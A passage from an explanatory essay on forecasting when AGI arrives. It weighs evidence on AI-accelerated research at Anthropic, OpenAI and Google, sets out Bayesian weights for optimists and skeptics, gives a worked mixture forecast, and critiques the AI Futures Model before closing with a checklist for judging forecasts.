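2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor must rise by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.

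3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that labor must now be about 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. That depends on the speedup feeding back into itself without hitting a bottleneck. METR found no clear bottleneck, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

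The redactions are the study's biggest weakness for an outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public numbers also depend on the method of analysis. Other ways of analyzing the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gives 1.4.

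*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gives two other explanations that skeptics can offer. The model may have used more compute than the trend, which would make the jump temporary, or Anthropic may tune its models to its own benchmarks. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter, suggested as a compromise that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

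Hardly anyone predicted a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so a careful forecaster moved toward later dates in 2025 and then found progress faster than he had expected. Optimists would have been less surprised than skeptics, since many optimists expect AI to automate AI research. Suppose optimists gave a result like this a 40% chance, skeptics who expected a gap 20%, and skeptics who expected slow progress 10%. The evidence then doubles the odds that scaling is sufficient, relative to a lasting gap. A larger ratio would be hard to justify, because the acceleration, too, is on tasks with clear answers.

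Given this result, the forecaster should reduce the weight on the skeptics' model and also bring its dates forward, because faster research should lead to any missing ingredient sooner.

### Naam's argument from internal data

The technology writer Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion from work inside other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks their employees gave to AI. For the same models at 80% success, the horizons he estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was over 110 times too high for both.

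The estimated horizon for the best models available on September 1 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He praises METR and the AI Futures Project for working without such data, but thinks it is time for them to update.

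OpenAI's agents performed unevenly on research tasks, according to its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running finished models).

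The gap is real but probably much smaller than 133-fold. Naam's 26.7 hours is an estimate from another index, not a METR measurement. METR's own 80% figure was about 3 hours in May. Doubling every four months, it would have reached about 6 hours by September, which is 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The two kinds of task are also timed differently, because METR times people who are often new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. In a small early check by METR, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If a similar difference applied here, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

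Naam answers several other objections in an addendum, including the possibility that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR's tasks are mostly ones that a person has completed, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that can't be fixed. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could drastically shorten the 80% horizon while barely affecting the 50% horizon. But researchers may delegate mainly what they expect agents to do well, which would inflate the internal figures.

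OpenAI's data have further limits. The Rundown AI notes that in an earlier release, OpenAI's success charts excluded uncertain outcomes, and people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

Skeptics who expected a lasting gap would have predicted poor reliability on real work, and perhaps given a 60% chance to a shortfall this large. Optimists who extrapolated METR's plot directly to the workplace would have given it very little chance. But many optimists expected real work to lag by a year or two, so 40% for the camp as a whole seems fair. Naam's strongest evidence is the slow growth between June and October, because the definition of a task affects the growth rate less than the level. But four months is a short period, and one company's agents are a small sample.

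### The revised weight

Suppose again that the skeptics' starting 40% is split evenly between those who expect slow progress on tests and those who expect a lasting gap. The percentages below are guesses at what each group would have said in advance.

| Evidence | Optimists | Skeptics who expected slow progress | Skeptics who expected a gap | All skeptics' weight afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
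| Starting point | | | | 40% |
| The 2022 tournament, tempered | 8 times as likely as for slow progress | | 8 times as likely as for slow progress | 27% |
| METR's horizons keep growing fast | 70% | 25% | 70% | 26% |
| Judgment tasks weak but improving | 50% | 70% | 70% | 33% |
| Anthropic's pace doubles | 40% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| OpenAI's and Google's agents unreliable on real work | 40% | 60% | 60% | 26% |

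The skeptics end with a weight of about 26%, nearly all of it from people who expected a gap. The reports of November 2026 almost cancel out. Anyone who updated on only one would have reached a very different answer, which is easy to do because Cotra's and Naam's articles support opposite updates and appeared two weeks apart.

The answer depends on how much the forecaster trusts each source. Leaving out the Anthropic study because of the redactions gives 42%, and leaving out the internal task data gives 19%. It also depends on the starting weight. A forecaster who started at 10% would end at 6%, and one who started at 70% would end at 56%. The evidence has only slightly narrowed the range from the historical record.

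### How updates go wrong

Many skeptics give no probabilities, only words such as "unlikely." If optimists gave an event 70% and it happens, the likelihood ratio in their favor is 14 if the skeptic meant 5% and 1.75 if the skeptic meant 40%. A fair forecaster would ask the skeptic for a number and use 1.75 if the skeptic refuses, to avoid penalizing the skeptic for a view they never stated.

Bets help less than people expect. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thought success was at least 91% likely, but Marcus could have accepted them at any probability below 91%. The bet provides a clear test of the disagreement and indicates one camp's probability, but it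 reveals almost nothing about the other's.

Throughout the scaling dispute, both camps have also reworded their claims after the fact. The new claim may be sensible, but the forecaster should score the old one and give the new one a fresh probability. A theory that would have fit either result has to divide its probability between them, so the actual result supports it less than it supports a theory that specifically predicted that result.

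Company goals need the same care. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," meaning a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition specifies no success rate, so it fits an agent that completes one in ten of these tasks as well as one that completes nine in ten. OpenAI also set the goal and judged the result itself.

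The choice of benchmark can determine the answer before anyone collects data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's plot the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Naam prefers 80% success on company work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning in a setup that developers have not focused on in training.

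*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so whether progress looks exponential or stalled depends partly on the measure. Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a new version gets 99.9%. A skeptic can describe this as a gain of less than one percentage point, while an optimist can describe the same improvement as a rise from 69 to 693 in the number of steps the AI completes in a row without error half of the time.

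The best protection is to have each camp nominate half of the signposts and both camps give probabilities for all of them. These three signposts use existing measures. The probabilities are again illustrative, and the skeptics' weight starts at 26%.

| By the end of 2027 | Optimists | Skeptics | Skeptics' weight if it happens | Skeptics' weight if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's staff judge at least one in ten AI-designed evaluations useful | 75% | 35% | 14% | 48% |
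| OpenAI or Google reports an 80% horizon above four hours on its own employees' tasks | 50% | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| An outside assessor finds Anthropic improving at three times its pace before October 2025 | 45% | 12% | 9% | 36% |

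## Work through a combined forecast

A forecaster who has a definition, a model for each camp and a weight can work out a timeline on paper. The inputs in this example are illustrative. They fit the evidence on past disputes and recent progress reasonably well, but nobody has measured them, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### A definition and two models

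The example forecasts only whether a system that meets LEAP's definition of AGI is on sale, and leaves out the panel's vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* specifies that the AI has to beat professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at using AI tools. The example also assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The optimists' model gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 85% by the end of 2035 and 92% by the end of 2040. The remaining 8% covers AGI arriving later or never, since money, chips or data could run out.

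The skeptics' view is harder to turn into dates, since "scaling will not get there" only describes what won't work. One way is to treat AGI as waiting for a missing idea. Suppose that from the end of 2026 researchers discover the idea at a constant rate of 5% a year, and that companies then need three years to build a system around it. The chance that nobody has found the idea after x years is e^(−0.05x). For AGI to exist by the end of year t, someone must find the idea by the end of year t − 3, which allows t − 2029 years of searching. So from the end of 2029 onward,

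P = 1 − exp(−0.05(t − 2029))

This gives a 5% chance by the end of 2030, 26% by 2035 and 42% by 2040, with a median in late 2043. The average wait for the idea is 1/0.05, or 20 years, slightly longer than the wait in the cases of neural networks and statistical translation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo considers something similar, a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend.

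The formula makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that the chance of success is the same every year, even after ten fruitless years, although most people would take that as a sign that the idea is hard to find. The second is that only one idea is missing. If AGI needs two, and researchers look for both at once with a 5% chance of finding each one per year, the chance of having both by 2035 is 26% of 26%, or 7%. If LeCun, Marcus and Chollet are each right about what is missing, this model's dates are much too early.

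### Mix the models and vary the weight

The evidence up to late 2026 left the skeptics with a weight of about 26%. Many of the numbers behind that were guesses, so the forecaster rounds it up to 30%. The two camps disagree about how AI works and not just about facts, so the forecaster takes a weighted average of their probabilities. For 2035, that is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 26%, or about 67%.

| By the end of | Optimists | Skeptics | Mixture, skeptics at 10% | Skeptics at 30% | Skeptics at 60% |
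| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 60% | 5% | 54% | 43% | 27% |
| 2035 | 85% | 26% | 79% | 67% | 50% |
| 2040 | 92% | 42% | 87% | 77% | 62% |

With a weight of 30%, the forecast passes 50% during 2032 if the optimists' probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2035. With a weight of 60%, it passes 50% at the start of 2036.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones deserve more research.

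| Input (value in the example) | Lower value | Forecast for 2035 | Higher value | Forecast for 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics' weight (30%) | 10% | 79% | 60% | 50% |
| Optimists' chance by 2035 (85%) | 70% | 57% | 95% | 74% |
| Yearly rate of discovery (5%) | 2.5% | 64% | 15% | 77% |
| Years to build (3) | 1 | 69% | 6 | 64% |

The weight affects the combined forecast most, but the optimists' own estimate matters almost as much because it makes up 70% of the mixture. Forecasters who focus only on the weight may therefore overlook an optimistic model that is too confident even if scaling works.

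The forecast also depends on the assumption about slowdowns. A 15% chance that governments or companies delay AGI until after 2035 would lower the forecast from 67% to 57%, about as much as raising the skeptics' weight from 30% to 47% would.

### Let AI join the search

The skeptics' model should allow for AI now speeding up AI research, whereas the example so far assumes that people look for the missing idea at their usual pace. Cotra inferred from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic that algorithmic progress there had sped up two to three times. Tripling the rate of discovery to 15% a year is a generous assumption, because it applies the top of Cotra's range to the whole field from the start.

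| By the end of | Skeptics, at triple the rate | Mixture, skeptics at 10% | Skeptics at 30% | Skeptics at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 14% | 55% | 46% | 32% |
| 2035 | 59% | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| 2040 | 81% | 91% | 89% | 85% |

The skeptics' median moves from late 2043 to the summer of 2034. Someone can therefore agree with LeCun that language models lack something essential and still have good reason to prepare for AGI in the mid-2030s. Raising the skeptics' weight from 10% to 60% now lowers the forecast for 2035 by 13 points instead of 29.

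The forecast for 2030 barely changes, because building still takes three years. If AI also cut building time to one year, the skeptics' chance by 2030 would be 36%, and the mixture with a 30% weight would rise to 53%.

Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, but found it plausible that AI can't keep learning as it works and that it needs far more data than people do. He would not have been surprised if AI had come only a small fraction of the way to human level on both. But he thought much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research anyway, since a company can pool what all its deployed agents learn and retrain its models often. He expected new paradigms to follow soon after research sped up.

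### The idea may be hard to check

A skeptic can reply that AI speeds up only research whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon at 50% success is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's tasks. The estimate's author had expected it to be about four times as long, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. Checking whether a new AI design can learn a job from a handful of examples is much harder than checking whether a program passes its tests, and might take years and an expensive training run.

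METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains a formula that helps to quantify the objection. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

To triple the rate of discovery, AI must do two thirds of the work. In its model, METR assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, for a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. If only a third of the search for the missing idea is easy to check, and AI can do only that third, the speedup cannot exceed 1.5 times, however good AI becomes at its share. At that limit, the rate of discovery would be 7.5%, and the forecast for 2035 would be 70% instead of 77%.

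The missing ingredient could also be what a good researcher needs. If current systems can't plan or learn efficiently, they may be poor at discovering how to build a system that can. The speedup is then least likely in the one case where the skeptics' model depends on it.

Still, a large part of the search may be checkable. AI can run the tests on small models that researchers use to predict how larger ones will perform. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. But those tasks also had verifiable answers, so the results don't settle the objection.

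A forecaster who finds both sides plausible can give each rate a 50% chance. The skeptics' probability for 2035 is then the average of 26% and 59%, or 43%, and the combined forecast is 72%. This doesn't count the acceleration at Anthropic twice, because the skeptics' weight and their dates are separate inputs.

### What experts expected AI to do for AI research

In August 2025 or shortly before, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a threefold speedup. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

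The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, while the experts' changed only slightly, to 20.5%. Better scores on day-long tasks did little to change either group's forecast, since many participants already expected them. Most of the groups' disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become good at long, open-ended research.

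If we use the experts' 20% as the chance that the rate of discovery triples, the example's forecast for 2035 rises only from 67% to 69%. But the survey came before the evidence from Anthropic, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips, and more chips wouldn't necessarily help anyone find a missing idea.

LEAP's much larger panel has forecast several signs of faster AI research. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months from the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May, it would have passed eight hours in late October 2026.

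The Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier survey, in late 2025, on whether AI would speed up its own development. The median expert expected large data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. The experts gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032, and superforecasters gave the same chance for the end of 2033.

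The panelists often gave similar numbers for opposite reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. A crash in AI investment would confirm one group's view and refute the other's, but a forecaster who saw only the numbers would think the two groups agreed.

LEAP's overall timeline is also much later than the one in the example. Its experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even the skeptics' missing-idea model gives 39%, so no choice of weight could bring the mixture down to 20%. On its own, that model would give 20% only if the discovery rate were 2.2% a year, which means an average wait of 45 years. Using that rate in the mixture lowers the 2035 forecast only to 63%, because the optimists' model still has 70% of the weight.

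The panel has underestimated AI several times, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than it forecasts. But the example's inputs may be too optimistic, and anyone who publishes its result should explain why it differs so much from the forecast of a panel of more than 300 experts.

### How the AI Futures Model treats its own errors

The best-documented published forecast comes from the AI Futures Model, which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

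1. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of an AI company's programming. The original version extends METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks is enough. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling comes more easily than the last.

2. In the second stage, AI acquires research taste as good as the best human researcher's. The time this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back.

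3. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it depends more on extra compute.

The forecasters run many simulations with different settings to produce a distribution of dates. The dates depend heavily on some of these settings. One of the original model's 33 parameters, which determines whether doublings get easier, could alone move the date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049. This is partly why METR's simpler version has 8 parameters.

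By August 2026, the project had added two other ways to estimate when AI will be able to do all the programming. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

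The starting value is the weakest part of this forecast. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027, while Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would push it back to spring 2030.

Each author then weighted the three methods and combined the results. The methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because he saw the methods as independent. But they all fed into the same larger model, so they were less independent than they looked. The authors also conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

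Three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's findings at Anthropic. They disclosed that even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. That is a log score of at least 3.2, which is poor for any forecast. The three methods had agreed, but their agreement did not protect the forecast because they shared an error.

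The authors responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and compared the result with five simpler models. The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and the simpler models gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to update if one of the simulations is roughly right. But the model had given METR's estimate such a low probability that the estimate is also evidence against the model itself. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, the odds should have shifted at least fivefold toward the rival. The authors looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusions.

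All these alternatives extend recent trends, so they measure different things but share the assumption that scaling works. They are versions of the optimists' model in the worked example. In the note on its simpler version, METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI or progress "hits a wall." By that it means that compute and staff grow more slowly, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful things to spend money on. An architectural skeptic would want to know how likely that is, but the note gives no probability.

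The AI Futures forecasters do allow for unknown errors, but they set the allowance by judgment. Their model gave automated programming a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Giving the missing-idea model a weight of about 15%, and their model the rest, would have lowered both figures by almost the same amounts. Automated programming is an easier goal than AGI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Halstead gave unknown errors about half the weight that the example gives the skeptics.

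The authors share one model but make very different allowances. These are their August forecasts for automated programming, from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

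Their medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Reporting only the medians would leave out most of the disagreement, which is about how wrong the model could be. A named alternative, such as the missing-idea model, has an advantage over a general allowance for error because evidence can raise or lower the alternative's weight.

### A checklist for judging someone else's forecast

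1. What exactly is the forecast about? It should specify the tasks, the level of skill, the cost and the judge, and whether it assumes that nobody slows AI down. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that its supplementary material had implied an adjustment for slowdowns, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming there would be none.

2. Who answered, and how did they come to be chosen? Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, so a panel's makeup can move its dates by years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, count it as some evidence for early dates that some researchers at AI companies expect automated programming soon. It is weak evidence, because companies with thousands of staff would probably employ a few such people in any case.

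3. Did the experts reach their views separately? Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If all three gave similar figures, they would count as fewer than three opinions.

4. What formula combined the answers? A forecast that averages dates across camps can settle on a year that neither camp expects. Readers should be able to recompute the result from its parts.

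5. How much weight does the forecast give to the chance that its main model is wrong, and what dates follow if it is? If the answer is only an "unless," the reader has to supply the missing probability.

6. Which input changes the result most, and what supports it? In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated programming from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

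7. What would change the forecaster's mind, and will anyone be able to measure it? In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled or did worse. That is a good signpost because it can count in either direction. He also worried that METR would have all but given up measuring time horizons by 2027, and by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.
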